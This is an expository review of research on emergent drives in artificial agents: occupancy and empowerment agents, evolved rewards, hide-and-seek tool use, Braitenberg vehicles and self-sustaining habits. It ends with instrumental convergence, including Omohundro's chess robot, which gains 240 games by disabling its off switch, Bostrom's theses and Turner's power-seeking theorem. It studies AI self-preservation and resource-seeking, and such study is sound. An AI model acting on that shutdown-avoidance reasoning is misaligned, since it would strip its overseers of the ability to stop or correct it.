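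In another gridworld, the agent was a "mouse" chased by a "cat". The mouse had a single source of food and a home that the cat couldn't enter. The occupancy agent fled from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving. It often teased the cat and then drew it away from the food by running round an obstacle, clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A reward agent that received a point for every step it stayed alive also led the cat round the obstacle, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise.

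The researchers also tested a cart with a pole hinged to it. A run ended if the cart hit the edge of the track or the pole leaned more than 36 degrees. The reward agent kept the pole nearly upright, the safest position, while the occupancy agent swung it from side to side within the limit.

In the fourth environment, an agent could press a lever to open or close a fence that confined a randomly moving "pet". With β = 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because it gained only from being able to choose whether to press the lever. With β = 1, it left the fence open almost all the time. The researchers describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the agent gained from the pet's freedom only because the pet's position was part of the state whose entropy it was maximising, so it would have done the same for a ball that rolled about at random.

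In these small environments the researchers gave the agent an exact model of its world, including which states were absorbing, and calculated the best policy. The results show what the objective favours, but not whether an agent could learn to behave this way before it died. Some evidence about learning comes from a simulated four-legged robot, which the researchers trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They set the external reward to zero and ended a run whenever the robot's torso touched the ground or rose too high. The robot learned to keep its balance, walk, spin and sometimes jump. When they gave it an energy level and put food far away, it went straight to the food and then wandered about. It could learn from falling because a fall in simulation only ends the run, whereas a real robot might break.

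They also compared occupancy with empowerment. In the four rooms, the empowerment agent alternated between the middle of a room and the food, and with the cart it kept the pole close to upright. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an earlier version of the study, explains that the empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, to keep the calculation manageable, and then moved to the best neighbouring square. The occupancy agent, however, took its whole discounted future into account. Some of the empowerment agent's monotony may therefore come from its short horizon.

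### Two related theories

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) reached a similar idea through physics. They proposed a "causal entropic force" that pushes a system towards states from which many different futures are possible. Physics Today's *simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* reports that when they added this force to simulations of simple objects, a particle moved to the centre of its box, and a pendulum on a sliding pivot swung up and stayed upside down. In other simulations, which reproduced tests used on animals, the objects behaved in ways that resembled tool use and cooperation.

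It is less clear whether the force follows from the theory. *Comment* (2013), a reply to their paper, argues that if time advances in steps and random noise is equally strong everywhere, a system's possible paths have the same entropy wherever it starts. No direction then leads to more possible futures, so the force is zero. The reply allows that walls might change this, and that measuring entropy relative to a reference process might produce the reported force, but the original paper does not specify such a process. The criticism concerns the derivation, and a programmer can still build an agent that seeks varied futures, as the occupancy simulations show.

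Under the free energy principle, a theory from neuroscience, agents have almost the opposite aim. They act to make their observations unsurprising, meaning close to a desired set of states, such as a healthy range of body temperatures. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested one version of the principle and found that it produced much less varied behaviour than occupancy did. They also proved that in a deterministic world with an unlimited, discounted future, this version is equivalent to maximising a reward of 1 in every state except the absorbing ones, which amounts to a reward for survival. The principle is a weaker example of an emergent drive, because somebody has to specify the desired states.

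The review *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) treats all these theories as variations on the occupancy formula, though by its own account the match with empowerment is only approximate. Its acknowledgements mention a grant to "R.M.B.", the initials of one of the creators of the occupancy principle, which may explain why it uses that formula as the common framework. The table combines the review's comparison with problems that other researchers have pointed out.

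| Theory | What the agent seeks | How the occupancy formula changes | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum occupancy | Varied actions and states | No change | It could play an enormous roulette wheel for ever. |
| Empowerment | Many results that it can reliably choose between | β is negative, so unpredictable results lower the score | It could play with one controllable toy for ever. |
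| Information gain | Observations that change what it believes | States stand for beliefs, and β is large | It could watch a screen full of noise for ever. |
| Causal entropic forces | Many possible futures within a fixed time | The agent looks a fixed distance ahead, and β is large | No force arises if noise is equal everywhere. |
| Free energy principle | Observations close to a desired set | Distance from the desired set carries a penalty, and action entropy drops out | It could stay in a dark room with food and water. |

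The review uses "objective" only for the one permanent aim and "drive" for a temporary need that serves it. For example, thirst helps an animal to keep moving and disappears once the animal has drunk. Real animals may or may not have a single permanent objective, but this is a fair description of the simulated agents, which stopped searching for food when they had enough energy.

### Agents that get stuck

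Curiosity rewards can also produce unwanted drives. Rewarding an agent for prediction errors draws it towards noise, so Schmidhuber rewarded improvement in its predictions instead. Researchers now call this attraction to noise the "noisy TV" problem, and Belikov describes another remedy. An engineer trains a second model to guess which action led from one observation to the next. To do this well, the model has to represent what the agent can affect and can ignore everything else. If the engineer calculates surprise only from those representations, random flicker on a screen should no longer earn a reward.

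Rewarding an agent for gaining information does not always lead it to learn something useful. Belikov points out that each throw of a fair die gives an observer log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, of information about how the die has landed. An agent that is rewarded for gaining information about the current state of the world could therefore keep throwing dice forever.

Occupancy agents can also be drawn to noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made one of their four rooms noisy, so that an agent inside it moved to a random neighbouring square whatever action it chose. With β = 0 the noise has no value in itself, but with larger values of β the agent spent more time in the noisy room. Agents that looked further ahead were less attracted to the room, because they couldn't reliably get back to food from there.

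Empowerment avoids this trap because noise lowers mutual information, but an agent maximizing it can get stuck on anything that is easy to control. Belikov calls this "camping on a toy". For instance, an agent might keep flipping a switch with many settings, or write random symbols in a notebook and read them back. Other agents can also serve as toys. If two agents take turns sending messages and each answers predictably, both can reach an empowerment equal to the logarithm of the number of possible messages. With 64 possible messages, this is 6 bits per exchange, three times what the robot gets from moving about its floor, even if the messages mean nothing.

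Looking only one step ahead can completely hide an agent's influence. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons, then presses one again, and a light comes on only if it pressed a different button the second time. If the agent presses at random, neither press alone gives any information about the light, so Belikov's one-step measure is zero at both steps. The agent's empowerment over two steps is 1 bit. An agent with a continuous range of actions has the opposite problem, because it can increase the measure by making ever larger movements unless an engineer sets a limit.

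Agents can also get stuck moving their own limbs in a related method called skill discovery. The agent receives a different code for each skill and earns a reward when another program can tell from the resulting states which code it received. The method is meant to produce useful skills, such as walking in different directions. Belikov notes that the agent can earn the same reward by waving its manipulators in patterns that are easy to tell apart, or by taking only a few steps in a different direction for each code.

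Most of the evidence for these failures comes from analysing formulas or tiny invented environments. It shows what the objectives permit, but not how often trained agents behave this way. Belikov doubts that better reward formulas can solve the problem, so he proposes testing agents with scarce resources. In his design, an agent's movements become weaker and less accurate as its energy runs down. Low energy would then reduce its empowerment, and an agent that looked far enough ahead would leave its toy to recharge, much as people hooked on a video game still have to stop and eat. If this works, it will curb one unwanted drive but give the agent another, to obtain energy.

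### Whether the modeller has smuggled survival in

One objection to these results is that the agents avoid death only because the researchers modelled death as a state with no options. Klyubin and colleagues are open about this in a footnote, where they suggest that a natural way to make empowerment sensitive to a predator is to assume that all of an agent's actions have the same effect once it is dead. Similarly, the cart "dies" when its pole leans more than 36 degrees only because the researchers chose that limit.

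The objection is stronger against occupancy than against empowerment. With β = 0, the occupancy formula counts available actions, whether or not they do anything. Suppose a programmer lists four actions for a robot in the pit, none of which has any effect. The robot can still choose among them at random, so the pit is now worth 20 bits, as much as the open floor, and the drive to avoid it disappears. Empowerment counts distinct results, so the four useless actions still give 0 bits. To give a dead robot any empowerment, a programmer would have to pretend that it could still influence what it observes.

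The survival drive requires both a world in which death removes options and an objective that values having them. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a small change to their formula that scores an agent on how closely its choices match a default policy. Many existing algorithms include such a term. If the default is to choose each available action equally often, the agent can get the maximum score of 0 on the open floor, and it also scores 0 in the pit, where it has only one action. This agent has the same information about death as the original agent, but no reason to avoid it.

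The researchers supplied both the objective and the definition of death, and they acknowledged that "our framework implicitly incorporates a survival instinct". The survival drive still meets the specification test, since no reward, rule or instruction specifies that the agent should survive. But anyone who reads the formula can predict it, so it would fail the stricter test of surprise that Ronald and his colleagues proposed. The mouse's trick of leading the cat away from the food is a more interesting example, because nothing in the objective or the definition of death suggests it. The trick does not depend on the occupancy objective, though, since the agent that earned a point for every step it stayed alive also used it. It seems to come from the combination of a cat, an obstacle and a need for food.

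Nobody specified the drive directly, so it also changes with the environment. In a large open space without hunger, obstacles or death, the occupancy agent moves at random. The drive also depends on whether a loss is permanent. Five steps with no choice, followed by a return to the open floor, are worth 0.9⁵ × 20, or about 11.8 bits. The robot would therefore tolerate a temporary interruption much more readily than a permanent shutdown, which has the same value as the pit. This assumes that the agent knows what its world is like. Salge and colleagues note that an agent can only estimate its own empowerment from its model of the world. If the model leaves out the pit, the robot will walk into it as readily as onto any other square.

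## Motives that arise from evolution, rivals and the body

Occupancy agents acquire drives that nobody specified, but a researcher still writes the formula they maximise. In other experiments, the researcher specifies less. Simulated evolution can select the reward, rival agents can keep changing which behaviour succeeds, and a body can settle into stable patterns of movement without any task or reward.

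### The optimal reward problem

It seems natural to reward an agent for exactly what its designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that this can be a poor choice. They separated two numbers that usually coincide. Fitness is a score for an agent's whole life, such as the number of its offspring, while reward guides its learning during that life. The optimal reward problem is to find the reward that leads to the highest average fitness:

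r* = arg max E[ F(h) ]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from reward function r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. E averages over environments and chance events, and "arg max" picks the reward function with the highest average fitness. The agent's search for a good policy during each life is therefore nested inside a search for a good reward function across many lives.

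Singh and his colleagues ran the outer search by brute force, using a six-by-six grid that barriers divided into four rooms. In one experiment, food and water lay in separate corners, which stayed the same throughout an agent's life but differed between lives. After eating, the agent was not hungry for one step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after each drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step.

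The agent's reward could depend only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, which gives four combinations. The researchers tried 3,240 ways of assigning values to these combinations, over lives of 75,000 steps. The best reward function gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1.0 when it was only thirsty and 0.5 when it was neither. The agent was hungry nearly all the time, so the difference between the first two values mattered most. That difference is a penalty of 0.04 for thirst, although the fitness score does not include thirst.

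Every reward function that outperformed the best eating-only one penalised thirst. The penalty probably helped by giving the agent immediate feedback that drinking was worthwhile. Without it, an agent has to eat before it can learn that the earlier drink made the meal possible. But when avoiding thirst was too rewarding, agents drank so much that they did not eat enough.

### Playing with empty boxes

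A second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. When the agent opened a closed box, the box stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat any food inside. The box then opened fully and the food escaped. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 per step. Each meal again added 1 to fitness. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did then could raise its fitness.

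Singh and his colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper that followed in 2010, give the full results for this version:

| Situation | Best reward function | Best one based on eating alone |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open | −0.01 | −0.01 |
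| Hungry, neither box half-open | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward function briefly relieved a hungry agent's penalty when it opened a box, even an empty one. The agent therefore spent the first half of its life finding and opening boxes, which an onlooker might call play. Once food appeared, the agent immediately began eating at a nearly constant rate, while an agent rewarded only for eating still had to learn what boxes were for.

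The best agent also ran back and forth between the boxes. An open box took ten steps on average to close, and walking to the other box usually took fewer, so the agent could get more food by alternating. The agent rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

The 2010 paper added an experiment with a bird and a worm. The worm lay at the end of one of three short corridors, and the bird could see it only from the same square. Whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The researchers let the reward combine eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently:

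reward = a × (just ate) + b × (1 − 1/c)

"Just ate" is 1 after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The best weights were a = 0.147 and b = 0.989, so a meal was worth 0.147 and repeating an action after ten steps was worth 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89.

With this reward, the bird ate an average of 409 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61, and a bird rewarded only for eating ate about one. The last bird did badly because its model of the world was based on the assumption that each observation contained everything relevant. It predicted worms where it had found them before and had no reason to look elsewhere. The first bird's model was just as faulty, but the bonus for variety kept the bird moving.

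### Why the best reward can differ from the goal

These differences between reward and fitness depend on the agent's limitations. The agent with the boxes could have learned the best policy from a reward only for eating if it had unlimited time in an unchanging world, but its life was too short. The bird had a faulty model, which more time would not have fixed. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue that designers can improve a limited agent's performance by giving it a reward that differs from their own goal. Singh and his colleagues cite a similar argument by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, that evolution gives people a taste for food and sex because they do not understand the world well enough to have the most descendants by simply aiming to have them.

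This goes against standard advice in reinforcement learning, which is to use the reward to specify what an agent should achieve and never how. Singh and colleagues still consider the advice sensible for designers who write rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect the reward for an intermediate step without finishing the task. Their own rewards avoided this problem only because an extensive search had tested them against fitness.

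The rewards also last, unlike the "shaping rewards" that engineers often add to speed up learning. A shaping reward is designed to leave the best policy unchanged, and its effect wears off as the agent learns. In the experiment with the empty boxes, that effect would have had to last for 10,000 steps to help.

Singh, Barto and their colleagues argue that the experiments also support the idea of a continuum between extrinsic and intrinsic reward. Eating leads to evolutionary success fairly directly and play leads to it indirectly, but neither is evolutionary success itself.

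Whether these motives are emergent depends on how much the researchers contributed. The search set the penalty for thirst, but the researchers decided that the reward could depend on thirst. The bird's reward is closer to engineering, because the researchers included the bonus for variety expecting exploration to help, and left only its weight to the search. The evolved rewards are also unusually easy to inspect. After the search, the penalty for thirst is a number in a table that an engineer can read and change.

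### Evolution without a fitness score

Singh and his colleagues still had to write a fitness score. An earlier study, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992), had no such score, and natural selection was the only feedback. Its simulated creatures lived in a world with walls, plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees for shelter. They died if they ran out of energy or health, and could reproduce if they had enough energy.

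Each creature had two small neural networks. Its action network turned what it sensed into a move, and its evaluation network scored its current situation. The creature inherited the starting weights of both, but only the action network changed during its life. After each move, the learning algorithm made that move more likely in similar situations if the score had risen and less likely if it had fallen. For example, a creature whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 as it approached a plant would learn to approach plants.

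Nobody told the creatures that plants were good, and mutations produced evaluation networks of all kinds, including some that scored bad situations highly. A creature that gave a high score to being near carnivores would learn to approach them and would probably die before having many offspring. Over generations, selection would favour scores that led creatures to learn useful behaviour.

Ackley and Littman found that populations survived better with learning and evolution together than with either alone. They also reported the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that creatures once had to learn gradually becomes innate because those that need less learning do better. They described another effect, which they named "shielding", in which a well-adapted part of a creature protects a badly adapted part from selection. For example, a creature born with a habit of fleeing carnivores might survive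 even if its evaluation network scored carnivores favourably. Its evolved preferences would then be a poor guide to what it does, and a bad preference could persist unnoticed until its behaviour changed.

The 1992 study's evidence was thin by current standards. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it reported no confidence intervals, statistical tests or learning rates and came without code. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind of population, each capped at 2,000 steps. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted 1,075 steps on average, compared with 1,015 for learning alone, 864 for random walking and 837 for evolution alone.

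Results from the rebuilt world therefore support the claim that combining learning and evolution works best, but they make evolved goals look less important. Adding evolution to learning increased survival by only 6%, and some of this gain may come from the inherited starting weights of the action network. Evolution alone did slightly worse than random walking, but the limit of 2,000 steps may have given it too little time, so the experiment is weak evidence of what selection can do over a long run. Changing the form of the policy made a bigger difference than adding evolution. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the networks with short lists of rules, populations that could only learn lasted 1,149 steps, longer than the neural-network populations that could both learn and evolve.

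Faster computers now allow much larger simulations. In a study described in the Kempner Institute's *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, agents have no reward and change only through mutation and selection. The researchers varied the agents' senses and the size of the world, and the largest worlds held tens of thousands of agents over millions of steps. Some agents could sense only the square they stood on, while others could see nearby squares or had an internal compass. Some of those with a compass evolved to make long journeys. Since nobody rewarded travel, this is a clearer case of an unspecified tendency than the bird's reward. It also shows that what selection can produce depends on what agents can sense, because an agent can hardly evolve to hold a course if it cannot sense direction.

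### Hide-and-seek

Other agents can also make unspecified behaviour useful. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

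At each step the hiders received 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and −1 point otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move during the first 40% of each round, when neither team received points. The only other term in the reward was a penalty for straying too far from the play area, so no agent received points for touching a box or a ramp.

At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran away. After about 25 million rounds the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. The seekers responded by pushing a ramp against the shelter and climbing over its wall, so the hiders began to lock the ramps in place before building. The researchers expected the sequence to end there. But after about 380 million rounds the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because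 an agent could push itself forward even when off the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could move.

The reward stayed the same throughout, but the other team, which is part of each agent's environment, changed. Baker and his colleagues call this process an autocurriculum, because each team's progress creates a new problem for the other. It resembles the environment test, except that the agents changed the environment themselves. The box riding would also pass the test of surprise, since the people who built the simulation did not foresee it.

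The researchers compared this training with intrinsic rewards for novelty, one of which is larger for states the agent has rarely encountered. When the state included only the positions of the boxes, a lone agent learned to move them around. When it also included details such as speed and rotation, the agents handled objects less purposefully. This reward treats a new twitch as novel, just like a new arrangement of boxes, whereas in hide-and-seek an arrangement is useful only if it affects what the seekers can see.

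The researchers tested whether the skills carried over to other tasks by training the agents further on five tests of memory and object handling. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three of them than agents first trained to seek novelty or agents trained from scratch. The novelty-trained agents were slightly better at counting objects and slightly faster at learning to build a shelter. The researchers suggest that the hide-and-seek agents' skills were too closely tied to the game to be easily reused.

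These results make the tool use look like a tactic. A drive to control objects should show up in many situations, and the experiment provides little sign of one. The hiders locked ramps because seekers used them. If the hiders kept learning in a world without seekers, nothing would maintain the habit. They may not even have had a goal of keeping ramps away from seekers, since the network might only have learned which movements to make when a ramp was nearby. By contrast, the novelty-seeking agents had a motive to move boxes for its own sake but accomplished little by doing so.

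Competition might turn the tactic of controlling objects into a general tendency to seek control if agents trained against many kinds of rivals in many kinds of environments, and controlling objects helped in nearly all of them. Hide-and-seek shows how rivals could create pressure toward such a tendency, but its agents played only one game.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

Some machines appear to want things although they neither evolve nor learn. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of them in *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and two motors at the back, one on each side. A wire connects each sensor to one motor, which runs faster when the sensor detects more light.

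Suppose a lamp stands ahead of the vehicle and to its left, so the left sensor reads 3 and the right sensor reads 1. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the left wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings right, away from the lamp, slowing as the light fades. Braitenberg described this vehicle as afraid of light. If each sensor instead drives the motor on the opposite side, the right wheel turns faster and the vehicle swings left, speeding up until it hits the lamp. Braitenberg called this aggression.

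Two more behaviours appear if light slows the motors down. If each motor's speed is 4 minus the reading of its sensor, straight wires make the left wheel run at 1 and the right wheel at 3. The vehicle turns towards the lamp and gradually comes to rest in front of it, which Braitenberg called love. With crossed wires, it slows down near the lamp but turns away, as if looking for another one.

Braitenberg used these emotional words on purpose. He argued that building such a machine is much easier than working out its mechanism by watching it, and that observers tend to overestimate how complicated the mechanism is. An observer who did not know about the wires might credit the vehicle with a memory of lamps or a plan to destroy them. Observers could make the same mistake with the box-riding seekers, whose networks are far harder to understand than two wires.

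### Homeokinesis

Braitenberg's vehicles have fixed wiring. In *The Playful Machine* (2012), the physicists Ralf Der and Georg Martius let a robot change its own controller under a principle that Der called homeokinesis. The robot has no task, but it has a model that predicts its next sensor readings. A robot that only made these predictions as accurate as possible could succeed by standing still.

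Der and Martius therefore have the robot look backwards. After each step it compares the prediction with the actual reading and calculates how different the previous reading would have had to be to account for the error. The learning rule then adjusts the controller to make this difference smaller. With a single sensor, the quantity it minimises is

E = (prediction error / sensitivity)²

where the sensitivity is how much a small change in one reading alters the next. If the prediction error is 0.1 and the sensitivity is 0.5, E is 0.2², or 0.04. If the sensitivity rises to 2 and the error stays the same, E drops to 0.05², or 0.0025. The rule therefore makes a resting robot more sensitive to its own small movements, until a slight wobble grows into a large motion. The growth stops because motors have a maximum speed and because wild movements are hard to predict. What remains is movement that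 is lively but fairly regular.

The robot's behavior depends on its body. In one simulation, a ball-shaped robot that could shift weights inside itself began to roll, although nobody had written a rule for rolling, and over time it changed its axis of rotation. A robot with legs or a snake-like body develops other movements under the same principle, because different movements are regular for it. In a 2015 paper, *Novel Plasticity Rule Can Explain the Development of Sensorimotor Intelligence*, Der and Martius used a different learning rule, and a humanoid robot with its hands on a wheel began to turn it. They argue that curiosity and motivation may not need special units in a brain, because a rule for changing the brain's connections could be enough.

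That claim goes well beyond the evidence. The robots produce rhythmic movements that suit their bodies, but they do not look for anything they lack. Like empowerment, homeokinesis also has an objective, since E is a formula that somebody wrote.

### Habits that sustain themselves

Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling Habits as Self-Sustaining Patterns of Sensorimotor Behavior*, go further by removing the objective. Their simulated robot records what it senses, what its motors are doing and how both are changing. When it later comes close to a recorded situation, the record pushes it to change in the same way as before. Each record's influence fades over time but grows whenever the robot passes through a similar situation.

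A pattern of behaviour survives only if the robot repeats it often enough. Suppose the record of a movement loses 1 unit of weight per minute and gains 10 units each time the robot repeats the movement. If the robot repeats it every 5 minutes, the record gains more weight than it loses, but if the robot repeats it every 20 minutes, the record fades. In one experiment, the researchers first drove the robot's motor with a fixed rhythm and then handed control to the records. The robot kept moving back and forth in front of a light. This habit depended on the light and the robot's body as well as the records, because all three helped return the robot to the same situations.

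A habit persists because it leads to its own repetition, even if it does the robot no good. No score ranks one habit above another. By contrast, training maintained the second vacuum's trips to the charger only as long as they helped it collect more dust.

### Whether any of this is motivation

Researchers disagree about whether such behaviour counts as "motivation". Egbert and Barandiaran see a self-maintaining habit as similar to a living body, because both must keep acting to persist. On this view, a habit has its own standard, since some events help it continue and others destroy it. The robot would then have a simple kind of interest that no designer gave it.

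This argument applies to too many things. A candle flame draws in the air it needs and melts the wax that feeds it, and a draught can put it out, but few people would say that a flame is motivated to burn. Defenders can reply that a habit involves perception and action, which a flame lacks. That difference is real, but it makes the argument depend more on the robot's ability to respond to its surroundings than on self-maintenance.

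Baldassarre offers a more practical test by listing three functions of motivation. Motivation selects one behaviour among several, determines how much energy goes into it, and produces signals for learning. Braitenberg's light-avoiding vehicle meets only the energy condition, since more light makes it move away faster. The homeokinetic robot has a learning signal but does not choose between needs. The habit robot comes closer to meeting all three if it has several habits, because its situation and the weights of its records determine which habit takes over, and acting on a habit strengthens it. Ackley and Littman's creatures inherit evaluations that provide a clear learning signal and shape which actions they choose.

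None of these machines has a motive in the everyday sense, which usually includes feeling a want, but an emergent motivation requires less. The evolved preference for opening boxes clearly qualifies. A habit that returns the robot to the light after a small push also qualifies if it works from many starting points. The vehicle that avoids light does not qualify, because its builder wired that tendency in directly. Rolling is a borderline case, because the ball-shaped robot keeps changing how it rolls and does not clearly seek or avoid anything.

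No one yet knows whether self-organisation can produce richer motives. Belikov notes that bumblebees roll small balls without any external reward, and asks whether intrinsic rewards could lead artificial systems to play similarly. He proposes a network of many small agents, each with its own intrinsic reward and no shared objective, to see whether they would take on specialised roles. This experiment is still a plan, so for now the evidence comes mainly from simple simulated robots that roll, swing and repeat their movements.

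Even such simple habits can be awkward to correct. An engineer cannot remove the habit robot's swinging by changing its reward, because the robot has no reward. Switching the robot off would not help, since the records lose weight only while the program is running. The engineer would have to steer the robot through other movements until the old records faded. Nothing in the model would make the robot resist this, though one of its habits might happen to interfere.

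## Instrumental incentives: means that serve many goals

Switching a robot off interferes with almost any objective it might have, because it can do little to achieve that objective while it is off. The robot with self-sustaining habits is an exception because it has no objective. Some researchers argue that survival, resources and an unchanged goal help with so many purposes that most capable agents will have a reason to pursue them, an idea called instrumental convergence. Empowerment agents keep their options open because their formula rewards having options, whereas this argument applies to objectives as different as playing chess and counting grains of sand.

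### Omohundro's chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the argument in "The Basic AI Drives", a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. In *AGI-08 Talk*, an edited transcript of his presentation there, Omohundro (2009) asks the audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to succeed, and he assumes that a sufficiently powerful system can predict the effects of its actions, including effects on itself. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) adds the remaining premise that a robot can't play chess when it is switched off. The robot should therefore try to stop people from switching it off.

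Suppose the robot wins ten games a day and its objective is the number of games it wins over the next 30 days. Its owner plans to switch it off after five days. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it will win 50 games. If it spends the first day disabling the switch, it will win 290. It therefore has an incentive worth 240 games to disable the switch.

This result depends on conditions that the short argument leaves out. The robot would have no reason to disable the switch if its objective counted only today's games, if it had no way to reach the switch, or if it lost 300 points for disabling it.

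Omohundro applies the same reasoning to the robot's goal. An agent that loves books would do terribly by its own standard if an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, so it has a reason to protect its current goal. He allows three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its stored goal, or it might delete part of a goal that took up too much memory. It might also adopt a desire for revenge and show it to its rivals to try to deter them from attacking.

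Omohundro argues that a chess robot would have an incentive to improve its algorithm, because a better one would help in every later game. He doubts that engineers could prevent this by denying a powerful robot access to its own code or by making it averse to changing itself, since it could build another machine to do the forbidden computation. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains that the robot also needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors, so it will develop subgoals of acquiring both.

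### Bostrom's version

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) split the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent agent might want only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means would make success more likely for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

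Bostrom defines "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. A more intelligent agent is therefore more likely to notice what would help it reach its goals, so the usefulness of a means is a reason to predict that the agent will pursue it. Bostrom discusses five means that serve many goals and gives exceptions to most of them.

| Means | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
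|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal. | An exact copy could do the work instead. |
| Keeping the same final goal | The agent will go on acting for that goal. | Others will make a deal only if the agent changes its goal. |
| Better reasoning | The agent makes fewer bad decisions. | The agent can get reliable advice from someone else. |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials. | The technology costs more than it returns. |
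| Resources | Matter and energy are useful for almost any project. | The agent lacks the technology to use them, or rivals already hold them. |

Intelligence isn't always worth the resources it uses. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom is also less confident than Omohundro that agents will become consistent. Omohundro argues that someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, and that rivals will exploit inconsistencies like this. Bostrom replies that an agent that doesn't expect to meet such rivals loses little by staying inconsistent.

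He is more worried about resources, because even a modest goal can make an agent want them. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that it had counted correctly. One check might raise its confidence from 99% to 99.9%, and the next to 99.99%. The agent has no reason to stop unless checking sets back something else it cares about, though even a small setback from each check would eventually stop it.

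In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) defines drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an urge that takes willpower to resist. Filing a tax return helps people with most of their other aims by keeping them out of trouble, but nobody would say that people have a drive to file one.

"Drive" is also too strong a word, because the argument at first establishes only an incentive. The 240 extra games give the chess robot an incentive to protect itself, but this leads to a drive only if the robot comes to do so across many situations, either because it works out the advantage or because training has shaped its policy that way. A chess program on a phone has no representation of the power button, so it cannot respond to it, however well it plays. Shutdown experiments are needed to find out whether language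 models respond to such an incentive.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Omohundro and Bostrom argue for the claim from examples. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) set out to prove a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

In a toy example, a robot stands at a fork. The left branch leads to a single end state, in which the robot is permanently off. The right branch leads to a junction with three rooms, and the robot stays permanently in whichever room it enters. Only the end state determines the reward, and the rewards for the four end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is therefore equally likely to have the highest reward. Going left is optimal only when "off" has the highest reward, so going right is optimal in three quarters of draws.

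Turner and his colleagues define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions:

power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

V*(s) is the highest expected return available from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, and the fraction turns a discounted total into an average per step. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the power of "off" is 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the power of the junction is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. Empowerment ranks the two states in the same order, but it measures how many results an agent can bring about, while Turner's measure estimates how valuable the best result is likely to be.

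The theorem starts with any reward function and considers every way of rearranging its values among the states, so it does not require the rewards to be drawn independently. Suppose the four end states have rewards of 5, 2, 1 and 0. These values have 24 arrangements, of which 6 put the 5 on "off" and 18 put it in one of the rooms. So 18 of the 24 favour the right branch, even if the original function gave "off" the highest reward. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean that, whatever reward function one starts with, more of its rearrangements favour that action than the alternative.

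The proof uses the fact that the right branch contains a copy of the left, since room A, like "off", is a place to stay for ever. If an arrangement of rewards favours the left branch, swapping the rewards of "off" and room A produces one that favours the right. Different arrangements always produce different results when swapped, so at least as many arrangements favour the right branch as the left.

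The swap guarantees only that at least half of the arrangements don't favour the left branch. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli improved this bound in a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They show that in a small environment with one shutdown state, at least three quarters of the arrangements of any reward function make it best to avoid that state, the same fraction as in the toy case.

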